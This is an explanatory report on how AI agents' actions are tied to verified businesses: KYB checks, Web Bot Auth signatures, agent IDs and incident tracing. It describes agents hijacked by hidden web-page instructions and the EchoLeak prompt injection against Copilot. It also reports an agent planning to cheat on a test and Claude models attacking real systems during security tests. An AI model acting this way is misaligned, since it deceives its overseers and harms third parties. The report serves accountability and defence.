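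Banks have more experience with company checks, and the same researchers later tested them too. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (ICIJ, 2021) reports that they formed 12 real shell companies in places with different reputations and sought accounts from 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers for any representative would have been enough. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), their summary of the published study, reports that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, and paid little attention to how much money the customer offered to bring. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines, whoever is applying.

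Stricter formal rules have not clearly helped. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, repeated the shell-company experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 approaches. Offers requiring no documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share of approaches that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two pools of sellers differed, so compliance may not have worsened, but there is no sign that it improved.

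The main reform in that decade was the public register of beneficial owners, which Britain and the European Union championed. These registers did not verify what companies declared, and the British one had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since tightened its rules, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to verify their identity.

The United States has moved the other way. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report. Investigators who trace an agent to a Delaware company can therefore no longer count on a federal record of its owner. They depend on what a bank or the credential's issuer collected, so the quality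 of that private check matters more.

### Front companies with valid signatures

Software publishing already has something close to an operator credential. A developer applies to a certificate issuer, which checks the developer's identity and provides a certificate for signing programs. Windows then shows the user a verified publisher instead of a warning. Criminals want their malware to appear verified too.

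Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, investigated four leading sellers in the underground trade in code-signing certificates. According to The Register's *Suspicious cert-sellers give badware a good name* (2018), the researchers looked up the British companies behind some of the certificates. Some companies had existed for only about a month when they obtained one, and most were not primarily software developers. All of them were registered, so a check that only confirmed registration would have passed them.

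Shell and impostor companies still obtain code signing certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025) record a discussion within a voluntary body of certificate issuers and software companies. Participants described shell and impostor companies as the main form of abuse and theft of honest companies' certificates as relatively rare. One example was a small pizza shop with a certificate that required the issuer's most thorough checks. Some shells were old enough to avoid the extra scrutiny given to young companies. In other cases, criminals had taken over dormant companies in countries with weak controls on changes to their company registers.

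Issuers have tried video interviews for some applicants. Abuse fell until criminals began hiring people to appear on camera. The participants concluded that no realistic check would keep out well-funded criminals, though stricter checks filter out less capable ones and raise costs for the rest. They put more hope in detecting abuse quickly and revoking the certificate.

The largest measurement suggests that revocation is slow or never happens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3,216,113 signed Windows programs that were malicious or unwanted and linked them to 43,286 certificates. Recognized issuers had issued 23,252 of those certificates, so Windows would have treated their signatures as genuine. Issuers had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that had signed malware.

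Zhao and colleagues identified 193 certificates issued on another party's identity, 125 issued on an invented identity and 284 whose keys were stolen. They could not determine the cause of abuse for the other 22,650, about 97% of the total. Identity fraud was more common than key theft among the certificates with a known cause, but that group may not be typical. The study began with malicious files, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all certificates goes to dishonest applicants.

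Criminals also collect certificates from several issuers. Cyber Security News' *Actors Behind AppSuite-PDF and PDF Editor Used 26 Code-Signing Certificates* reports that the group behind a malicious PDF editor used front companies to get certificates from at least four issuers, several of them for identical company names. Zhao and colleagues found 315 cases in which malware evaded revocation checks because the same party held more than one certificate. An issuer that receives a complaint often finds and revokes related certificates among its own customers, but other issuers normally hear nothing. Participants at the 2025 meeting said that issuers' earlier attempts to share warnings directly had raised competition-law problems, and suggested passing the information through the police or national cybersecurity teams.

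A correct check can also become unreliable if a certificate is later stolen. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs*, attackers tricked support staff at DigiCert, a large certificate issuer, in April 2026 and stole 27 certificates, which were then used to sign malware. The verified name on a signature is therefore a good place to start an investigation, but it does not prove that the named company signed.

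### When people see the verified name

Web browsers once showed a company's name beside its web address if the site had an Extended Validation certificate. To grant one, the issuer checked that the site's owner legally existed. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll formed a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate. Browsers then displayed a name that visitors would associate with the payments company Stripe, although nobody had lied to the issuer.

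Most visitors apparently paid no attention to the business's name. When Google researchers hid it from some Chrome users, those users behaved much as before. In 2019, Chrome moved the name from the address bar to a panel that people have to open.

An operator credential should be less likely to be overlooked, because a hotel's software can check for it every time and turn away agents that lack one. The software could still confuse two companies with the same name unless it compares a unique code such as the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). A patient who gets a call from a dental practice's agent has only the name to identify the practice.

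### What an imperfect check lets through

These studies give no catch rate for KYB as a whole, because researchers can count only the front companies that have been discovered. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 companies apply for operator credentials and 1% of them are dishonest. If the check catches 80% of the dishonest firms and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest ones, it approves 20 dishonest firms and rejects 198 honest ones.

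| | Applied | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,900 | 9,702 | 198 |
| Dishonest | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,722 | 278 |

About 0.2% of the admitted firms are dishonest, down from 1% of the applicants. Of the 278 rejected firms, 198 are honest, or 71%. If *p* is the share of applicants who are dishonest, *c* the share of those the check catches and *f* the share of honest firms it rejects, then the dishonest share of admitted firms is

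p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The result depends heavily on the share of applicants who are dishonest. If it were 5%, the same check would admit 100 dishonest firms, about 1.1% of all firms admitted. A credential that gives access to many services would probably attract more dishonest applicants.

A small share of firms can also cause a large share of the harm. If each dishonest firm's agents caused 100 times as many incidents as an honest firm's, the 20 dishonest firms would account for about 17% of all incidents. At 500 times, they would account for about half. So even with an imperfect check, the operator's name can be enough to trace most incidents if most are honest firms' mistakes, but it is less likely to be enough when the harm is deliberate.

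Even a front company's credential has some use, because a hotel can block every agent that carries it and police can start an investigation with the verifier's documents and payment records.

Applicants can also try more than one verifier, as criminals have done with issuers of signing certificates. If four verifiers each caught 80% of dishonest firms and made their mistakes independently, 59 of the 100 would get past at least one of them. The true figure would be lower, because verifiers that rely on the same registers would tend to miss the same firms. An honest firm that is wrongly rejected can also apply elsewhere, and a second verifier will probably approve it.

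As a remedy, verifiers could share their lists of rejected applicants. In the example, that would shut out 80 dishonest firms along with 198 honest ones, many of them probably small or new companies with thin records. Sharing only confirmed cases of abuse would spare most of the honest firms, but each front company could then do some damage before the other verifiers heard about it.

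## How an agent's actions are tied to a verified business

After the know-your-business check, the verifier has a file on the travel firm, but the hotel never sees it. The hotel sees a request over the internet and needs some way to connect it to the company the verifier checked. For decades, websites have relied on the name a program gives for itself and the internet address it connects from. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) points out that any program can copy another's name, and that cloud companies share and reassign addresses, so lists of trusted addresses soon go out of date. Agents add a further difficulty because the website sees an intermediary instead of the user's own browser, as Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes.

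### Digital signatures

The newer schemes rely on digital signatures. The firm creates two linked keys, which are large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, its software reduces the message to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but only the holder of the private key can create the signature.

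RSA, a common signing method, works with remainders. In a small example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the message's hash is 5, the firm raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The hotel raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. That matches the hash it computed from the message, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message so that its hash was 6, the check would fail. Working out the private key means finding the prime factors of 33, which is easy. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor those.

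A signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. To connect the key to a company, the hotel also needs a statement from someone it trusts.

### One booking request

Suppose the firm's agent wants to book two nights in Lisbon, and both the firm and the hotel use Web Bot Auth, a way of signing web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, sets out the current draft.

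Before the first booking, the firm creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on its website, say travelfirm.example. The verifier that ran the KYB check gives the firm a credential stating that this website, or this key, belongs to the legal entity it checked. Web Bot Auth does not supply that credential, and without the credential the hotel learns the name of the website but not which company is responsible for it.

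The agent writes its booking request and adds three items:

- the web address where the hotel can find the firm's public key
- a list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, with the time of signing, an expiry time and a code identifying the key
- the signature itself

The hotel's software reads the web address, fetches the key file, picks out the right key and checks the signature and the expiry time. It stores a copy of the file to check later requests without fetching it again. A small hotel would probably leave this work to the company that handles its web traffic, which can use the same stored keys for all the sites it serves.

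The software also has to record which web address each key came from. Otherwise, Meunier and Major warn, a fraudster can publish a key on a different website and send the hotel an ordinary signed request, so that the hotel stores the key. The fraudster can then sign a second request with the same key but give the travel firm's web address. Software that checks only whether the key is stored will accept the signature and attribute the booking to the travel firm. The firm can't detect or prevent this, because the hotel never fetches the firm's file. The draft therefore requires software to look up the web address and the key as a pair.

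Bookings also need more protection than the draft's minimum. The draft requires a signature to cover the hotel's domain and the address of the key, but not the dates, the price or the guest's name. Someone who copied the request, perhaps from a badly protected server log, could attach the same signature to a different booking at that hotel until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. The firm can also sign a hash of the request's contents, so that a changed booking would fail the check. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but a hotel that accepts bookings from agents has good reason to require it.

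If the check succeeds, the hotel should store the booking with the signature, the parts it covers, the web address and the time. It should also keep the public key and the company credential as they stood that day. The firm deletes old keys from its file when it replaces them, so without a saved copy, an investigator who needed to recheck the signature months later could not do so.

Stored copies also delay the response to a stolen key, as they do with the vLEI. Web Bot Auth has no way to announce that a key is no longer valid, so the firm can only delete it and publish a new one. Under the draft's example file, the hotel could keep its old copy for up to a day.

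### Identifying one copy of the agent

The hotel can now identify the firm but not which copy of the agent made the booking. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes a two-part identifier, with a system identifier shared by all copies and an instance identifier unique to each copy. The travel firm's might be "tripagent4:7f3a91". The ID also includes attributes, such as the system's documentation.

Chan and colleagues describe when an agent's identifiers should change. A new conversation gets a new instance identifier, but a saved conversation keeps its old one when a customer reopens it, because earlier incidents may help explain how the agent behaves now. If a customer asks for a second answer and then continues from both versions, each version gets its own identifier, linked to the original. If the firm replaces the underlying model, the system identifier changes.

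A Web Bot Auth signature can cover extra information, so the travel firm could add the instance identifier to each request and sign it. The hotel can rely on an ID only if four conditions hold, and Chan and colleagues connect three of them to attacks.

| Condition | Attack | What it would look like | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ID arrives exactly as its author created it | Tampering | Someone changes the instance identifier on its way to the hotel, which then blocks the wrong customer's agent | An encrypted connection |
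| The named author really created it | ID spoofing | A fraudster invents an ID and puts the travel firm's name on it | The author's signature, with a third party confirming whose key it is |
| The ID belongs to the instance that presents it | Instance spoofing | A fraudster copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent | A signature that binds the ID to each request or output |
| The hotel trusts the author | None listed | A front company signs its own IDs correctly | The KYB check, as far as it works |

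Chan and colleagues do not analyse trust in detail, or whether the attributes are accurate. Even an honest author can link to the wrong document or forget to update it. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published safety documentation.

The firm assigns the instance identifier, and the hotel can't check it. A careless firm could give several copies the same number, and a dishonest one could give a misbehaving copy a new number after every complaint, so the faults would look unrelated to the hotel. The identifier is therefore most useful when the firm is honest and wants help finding a faulty copy.

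### What each scheme proves

Several competing schemes now identify agents. Depending on the scheme, a successful check establishes control of a website, the legal entity behind the agent, or the permission of the person it acts for.

| Scheme | What a successful check establishes | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The sender holds a key published at a particular web address | In use at several large companies; the standard is a draft |
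| Agent Name Service | Who operates the agent, and whether its software matches the registered version, according to GoDaddy | An open project; its promoter gives no figures for use |
| vLEI with an Agent Mandate Credential | The legal entity, the officer who appointed the agent and the agent's limits | A proposal in a working paper |
| AGTP | The agent's permanent identifier and its owner, with a signed record of each action | One company's draft |
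| KYA-OS | Which agent is acting, for which person and with what permission, according to its promoters | Demonstrations; its promoters give no figures for use |
| Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay | The identity of the agent that asks to pay, with card-payment details | Early payments |

**Control of a website.** Web Bot Auth appears to have the most support. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme that July. According to Rijo, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and the web companies Vercel and Shopify have added support. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its implementation experimental and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Rijo gives no figure for the share of agent requests that carry a signature.

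The Agent Name Service also builds on domain names. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, says it would let a business verify who operates an agent and notice changes in its software or ownership. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard, so these are a vendor's claims. He does identify a real gap in relying on a domain. For example, a supplier could buy the agent that a company uses to compare suppliers, keep the agent's domain and software, and steer it towards the supplier's own products. Under Web Bot Auth, the signatures would look the same after the sale. The company would have to learn of the new owner from a registry or a repeated KYB check.

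The vLEI comes closest to what the KYB proposal needs, but extending it to agents is still only a proposal. In the travel firm's case, a Web Bot Auth signature could show which website sent the request, and a vLEI credential could show which company owned that website.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes building identity into a new protocol for agent traffic. Every request would have to carry an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID, and a service would refuse a request that had an Agent-ID but no Owner-ID. The Agent-ID is a hash of the document that records the agent's creation. The Owner-ID leads to a document with the legal identity of the person or organization accountable for the agent. If the travel firm sold its agent to another company, the agent would need a new creation document and therefore a new Agent-ID. This would solve the problem in Sine's example as long as the seller reported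 the sale.

AGTP would also link an agent's records in a chain. Each signed record contains the hash of the one before it, so deleting or altering an entry later leaves a visible break. The chain protects less well against the party that signs the records, which could rewrite an entry and rebuild everything after it. Others could expose the change only if they had kept the earlier hashes. Hood's draft comes from a single company, Nomotic, and was due to expire on 22 November 2026 unless renewed.

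KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) represents a user's permission as a signed credential with a stated scope. The identity company Vouched donated the design in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops open identity standards. The design has three levels, starting with login tokens that companies already use and rising to full audit records. DIF, which promotes the standard along with Vouched, reports that agents completed purchases in demonstrations that verified the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission. Verifying the human buyer can conflict with keeping users unnamed, unless the design hides the buyer's identity from the shop.

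Card networks can approach permission differently, because the bank that issued a card already knows the cardholder. In October 2025 Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built two payment schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. KYAPay, from the payments company Skyfire, puts identity and payment details into signed tokens. A hotel that uses a card network's scheme could have the network confirm the agent and the payment, but a valid payment doesn't show that the customer wanted twenty nights instead of two.

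### Unfinished standards

The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the protocol as its own draft on 1 September 2026. The group was already behind schedule. Under the charter and timetable on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the finished specifications were due to go to the IETF's steering group in April. A second planned standard would let websites use an existing identifier, such as a bot's domain name, to look up more information about the bot. This seems the natural place for a verified company name, but the timetable lists no document for that standard yet.

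The charter also limits the group's work to websites meant mainly for human visitors. It excludes interfaces built for programs, such as a hotel's dedicated booking interface for agents. It also excludes authenticating the person behind an agent, which suits a scheme that identifies only the operator.

Other IETF groups are working on permission. OAuth is the standard that lets people give an app access to something such as their calendar without handing over a password. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth working group met repeatedly in September to examine whether the standard's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals are at different stages, and discussing them doesn't make them standards.

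At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, that group held a joint session with one on the identity of running software. Flanagan reports that participants discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running copy of it, which existing standards have not always kept apart. A separate session, called AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do when people or other agents delegate work to them. That effort is at an early stage. The IETF's agenda set aside half an hour for open debate on the scope and charter of a possible group, and its rules barred presentations of draft solutions. As of early December 2026, a hotel can check a web signature but has no finished IETF standard for learning which verified company, running copy or delegated permission is associated with it.

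### Sub-agents

An agent may divide its work among sub-agents. For the trip to Lisbon, the booking agent might start one to compare hotels, one to look for flights and one to pay. The hotel will see requests from some of these sub-agents, and how much it can tell about them depends on which key they use.

The easiest arrangement is to let all of a firm's sub-agents sign with the firm's own key. Every request then carries a valid signature from travelfirm.example, and a hotel can't tell the sub-agent that compares prices from the one that pays. If a malicious web page takes control of the price-comparison sub-agent and makes it reserve 300 rooms, the signatures are valid even though that sub-agent was never supposed to book anything. Giving every sub-agent the private key also means that any one of them could leak it. The firm can reduce that risk by keeping the key on a separate system that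 signs requests for the sub-agents and logs which one made each request. The firm could then identify the compromised sub-agent from its logs, but the hotel still couldn't.

Sharing a key can also hide the business operating an agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other businesses run agents, signs its browser traffic with a shared service key. Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. Until a travel firm on the service has its own key, a KYB scheme has a serious gap, because a hotel gets a valid signature that identifies Amazon instead of the firm responsible for the agent.

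Separate keys and signed permissions solve most of this. The sub-agent creates its own pair of keys, and the firm signs a short token stating, for example, that the holder of this key may compare hotels in Lisbon for the next ten minutes. The sub-agent signs its request with its private key and attaches the token. The hotel verifies the request with the sub-agent's public key, which is included in the token, and verifies the token with the firm's published key. It can then see that the sub-agent acts for the travel firm and has no permission to book. If the sub-agent starts another one, it can pass on any of its own permissions but no others, as with the tokens of an A-corp.

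*HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), a draft for the IETF's group on web traffic, lists four ways to present a key: this kind of delegation by signed token, a key sent without any name, a key published at a web address, and a chain of certificates. Tokens suit the travel firm because it doesn't have to list a key in its public file for every sub-agent of its 40,000 customers. Meunier and Major advise websites to limit how many keys they accept from one file, to protect against deliberately oversized files. The firm should also issue fresh keys often, since a key that stayed with one customer for months would let hotels track that customer.

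If the sub-agent belongs to another company, signatures can record part of the link between the two agents. A Web Bot Auth request can hold several signatures, and one signer can include another's signature among the parts it signs. This is evidence that both took part, but Meunier and Major stress that it does not show that one authorized the other. Proving authorization requires a separate signed permission.

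Links between agents also depend on the operators knowing about them. In one scenario in *IDs for AI Systems*, a user's agent creates many sub-agents through different operators to make scam calls. Each sub-agent's ID links to the original agent, and the telephone company stores the ID with the record of each call. A user who expects this can avoid the link by opening a new agent with another operator and copying the instructions across by hand. An operator could look for similar instructions among one user's agents, but Chan and colleagues consider such measures more invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses. Comparing instructions also wouldn't help across operators that don't share data.

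### What a valid signature does not prove

Even with separate keys and every link in place, a signature proves only a narrow claim. In Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major explain, it shows that the holder of a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

**Authorization.** If the agent misreads "two nights" as "twenty nights", its signature on the wrong booking is still valid. To detect the error, the hotel needs evidence of what the customer allowed, such as a signed permission to book up to two nights for no more than €300. Flanagan points out that establishing an agent's authority doesn't necessarily require knowing who granted it, so the firm could confirm the limit without naming the customer. The hotel could use this permission to detect only errors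 that exceed it, so a booking for the wrong two nights would pass unless the permission also named the dates.

A valid signature does not show that a transaction is lawful. A customer who pays with a stolen card gets the same signature as one who pays with their own, and the firm may know no more than the hotel did about where the card came from.

An agent that has followed hidden instructions on a malicious web page still has its keys and still signs its requests correctly. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares agent identity to knowing who is knocking, which doesn't tell you whether to open the door. Some companies have therefore begun to check conduct as well. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces a system that keeps testing whether verified bots obey robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages that bots should not visit, and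 whether they slow down when a site replies that they have sent too many requests. This can expose a badly behaved crawler, but an agent could pass both tests while making 300 unwanted reservations, as long as it made them slowly enough.

A record of bad conduct is useful only if the operator can't easily escape it. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing in Web Bot Auth stops an operator from switching to a new web address, and they designed the scheme for honest operators that want websites to recognize them. A company credential makes it harder to escape a block by changing addresses, because the hotel can block the legal entity behind both. The operator would then need a new company, though a shell company is quick and cheap to set up.

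## How an incident is traced from an action to the people responsible

Suppose on a Friday evening the travel firm's agent books all 300 rooms of a Lisbon hotel for one weekend under invented guest names. The manager wants the bookings to stop, the rooms back on sale and someone to pay for those she can't resell in time. She has a company's name and an instance number, but she can't tell which of the firm's 40,000 customers, if any, is to blame.

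### From the hotel's record to the cause

The hotel's software stored each booking with its signature, the firm's public key and the firm's company credential. All 300 requests carry valid signatures from travelfirm.example and the same instance identifier, tripagent4:7f3a91. The hotel can block that instance without contacting anyone, and it then calls the firm.

A know-your-business (KYB) check collects a company's registered address and the names of its directors, but these won't help anyone reach a person who can stop an AI agent outside business hours. A credential meant for use in incidents also needs an emergency contact, and the verifier should test whether anyone answers.

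The hotel sends the firm the identifier, the times and copies of the signed requests. The firm uses the identifier to find the session in its logs and the customer account that opened it. Before acting on the match, the firm should check that its own log contains the requests the hotel received. If the requests are missing, someone may have stolen the key, or the logging may be faulty, and the customer may have had nothing to do with the bookings. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who can't afford to defend themselves. They suggest that an ID should probably never be the only evidence or be treated as conclusive.

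The firm should stop the agent without waiting to find the cause, because the same instance may be booking rooms elsewhere. Before stopping it, the firm should save the session, including the agent's memory and the web pages it read, and suspend any scheduled deletion. The firm can also search its logs for other hotels that received requests from this instance and warn them, which the Lisbon hotel can't do.

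Then comes the question of why it happened. The session log would look different for each of the likely causes:

| Cause | What the session log would contain | Who outside the firm needs the customer's name |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | A request to fill the hotel, perhaps from someone who works for a competitor | The police, or a court if the hotel sues the customer |
| Hijacking | A request for two nights, then a web page with hidden instructions, then 300 bookings | Usually nobody |
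| Malfunction | A request for two nights, then repeated attempts to make the same booking | Nobody |

The firm already knows its customer, so it can close the account or tell an innocent customer what happened without naming them to the hotel. Anyone else has a reason to ask for the name only if the customer deliberately instructed the agent to take the action. But a deliberate instruction can be hard to distinguish from a hijacking. A customer who wanted to hurt the hotel could put hidden instructions on a web page and send the agent there. The log would look like a hijacking, and the police would need to find out whether the customer controlled the page.

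In all three cases, the hotel can first seek compensation from the firm. An agent that can book 300 rooms for one customer lacks an obvious limit, so the hotel can argue that the firm was careless even if the customer or a third party meant harm. The argument may fail, especially if the hotel's own website contributed to the problem. If the firm pays for a customer's fraud, it can try to recover the money from the customer, whose name it has.

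### Two links, and whether anything can replace them

In this trace, the signature and the instance identifier linked the bookings to an agent, and the company credential linked the agent to a legal person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that any trace with legal consequences needs both links, and that a legal proceeding joins them. It describes a national system in China that ties an agent to a verified person or organization without revealing who that is to the services the agent uses. With each call, the agent proves that it has a verified principal, the person or organization legally responsible for it, and the service keeps the proof.

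He and colleagues define accountability as a path from an action to a principal that works when someone lawfully invokes it, that opens only through due process, and that ends at a specific person or organization instead of a probable match. They compare it with three alternatives:

- **Monitoring.** Someone can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue.
- **Reputation.** A bad record warns other hotels and may deter the operator, but it pays the Lisbon hotel nothing.
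- **Prevention.** A limit on bookings stops some harm. No limit stops all of it, and the harm that gets through is what someone has to answer for afterwards.

They consider all three useful alongside attribution, and they limit the claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, negligent harm and breach of contract.

The narrow form of the argument is hard to dispute, partly because it is almost true by definition that a lawsuit needs a defendant. But the hotel mainly wants its money. A deposit of one night's price on each booking would have given it compensation before anyone looked for a name, and for a loss of a few thousand euros, that is probably worth more than the right to sue a foreign company. Some legal measures don't need a named defendant either. American authorities can seize money through civil forfeiture, a proceeding against the property itself.

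Deposits work only when the victim dealt with the agent and could set terms in advance. A patient whom a dental agent phones every midnight for a week had no chance to ask for a deposit, and neither did the pedestrian in the argument for compulsory A-corps, so both need a company to complain to. Attribution therefore matters most when an agent harms outsiders or causes losses larger than any deposit.

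He and colleagues also claim without qualification that attribution is sufficient for a legal remedy, which goes too far. To win a negligence claim, the hotel has to show what the firm did wrong, and much of that evidence comes from the activity records that monitoring produces. The defendant also needs enough money to pay damages. He and colleagues concede that a "definite" principal may not be the responsible one. A criminal can pay, coerce or trick a real person into verifying an agent, and the trace will then lead to that person instead of the criminal, even if every step works correctly. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, since earlier real-name registration schemes all produced one. In a KYB scheme, a criminal can use a front company with a nominee owner for the same purpose.

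Signatures link an action to an agent only when the agent signs the request. If the travel firm's agent also phones the hotel's reception, the hotel has no signature for that conversation and must rely on ordinary evidence such as phone records. In the Chinese system, sub-agents can also share their parent's key, in which case an investigator can trace an action to the group but not to one member. This matters less when the principal is a verified business, because every sub-agent in the group traces back to the travel firm, so the hotel can still make its claim.

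A business name on the booking also lets the hotel manager call the firm directly. In the Chinese design, a victim cannot find out who is responsible and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace, which the police may not bother to do for a lost weekend at one hotel. He and colleagues defend this arrangement as necessary to keep identities from private parties. They note that organizations' identities are already largely public, unlike those of individuals, which is a reason to treat businesses differently. They also think that small businesses have a legitimate interest in hiding their names from the platforms they use.

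Their paper describes the system before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and reports no completed traces. Its case for the two links is based on legal reasoning, and nobody can yet tell whether such a trace resolves more incidents than the alternatives do.

### What investigators need besides a name

In 2025 researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the recipient doing anything. It was clear whose product had failed, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, could not fully explain the failure from public information. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed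 anyway. They also could not fully determine the weaknesses in the software around the model. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the records of the repair to judge whether the fix was adequate.

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They look for causes in how developers built the agent, in the conditions of the task, and in the agent's errors during it. They sort those errors by whether the agent missed information, misinterpreted it, made a bad decision or carried out a sound one badly.

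The 300 bookings could have many causes. Suppose the hotel's website made each booking but then displayed an error message. The agent concluded that the booking had failed and tried again under another guest name, and the travel firm's software didn't limit the number of attempts. The firm should have set a limit and the agent should have checked for a confirmation, but the hotel's false error message triggered the repeated bookings. An investigator who only identified the operator would have assigned the whole cost to the firm.

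To find this out, someone needs the following:

- **Activity logs.** These should contain the instructions, the pages the agent read, the model's reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, with times and identifiers.
- **System records.** The exact version of the model and the software, and a list of recent changes, help to show whether an update introduced the fault.
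- **Tool records.** In this case, they would include the contents of the booking basket before and after each attempt, and any error messages.

The travel firm holds most of the first and third, the model developer holds much of the second, and the hotel has the server log that would confirm the error message. Users also hold some evidence, such as their browser settings and the accounts they let the agent use.

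Investigators need to be careful when using a model's written reasoning as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat on a test, but they also point out that such text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. An investigator can test an explanation by running the agent again with one thing changed, which requires the same model version and settings. Anthropic did something similar after several of its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation. An outside investigator who knew only the company's name could not have run this test.

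Investigators can usually trace an incident without the customer's name. Ezell and colleagues recommend that logs carry anonymized user and session identifiers, which would let an investigator see that the same customer opened five suspicious sessions without learning who the customer was. Because a conversation can identify a person even without a name, they recommend including redacted logs in routine incident reports and giving fuller logs to investigators who ask.

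How often a trace can stop at the firm depends on how common each cause is, and public records don't show that. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to 2026 and labels the agent's role, the mechanism and the outcome. An agent based on generative AI had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the rest were researchers' demonstrations or responsibly reported flaws, so Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% describes their collection and not the risk of using agents. The same problem would distort any count of causes, because a researcher who hijacks an agent publishes the result, while a firm whose agent double-books a room probably refunds the customer and tells nobody.

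Methods for analyzing AI incidents are also at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). One approach it cites uses language models to propose possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the events that could have caused it. Investigators can use the tree to decide what to check, but they still need the logs to check it.

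### When the logs have gone

A hotel notices 300 bookings within hours, but a single false booking can take months to discover. If an agent reserves a room in March for a week in August, the hotel may not learn that the guest doesn't exist until nobody arrives.

By then, the logs may no longer exist. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The travel firm keeps separate logs and sets its own retention period. If it also deletes them after 30 days, the August incident can be traced no further than the firm's name.

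If the firm has no logs, the hotel can still complain to it and may still get its money. But the firm can't find the faulty session, tell whether a customer lied or an attacker interfered, or check whether the same fault affected others. It also can't prove that someone else was at fault, which is a reason to keep logs. However, logs may contain proof of the firm's own carelessness, so a firm worried about lawsuits may prefer to keep them only briefly.

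Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs them. They would set a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts for online purchases, as the travel agent does. They also suggest restricting who may have a no-storage agreement, because misuse is harder to investigate under such agreements.

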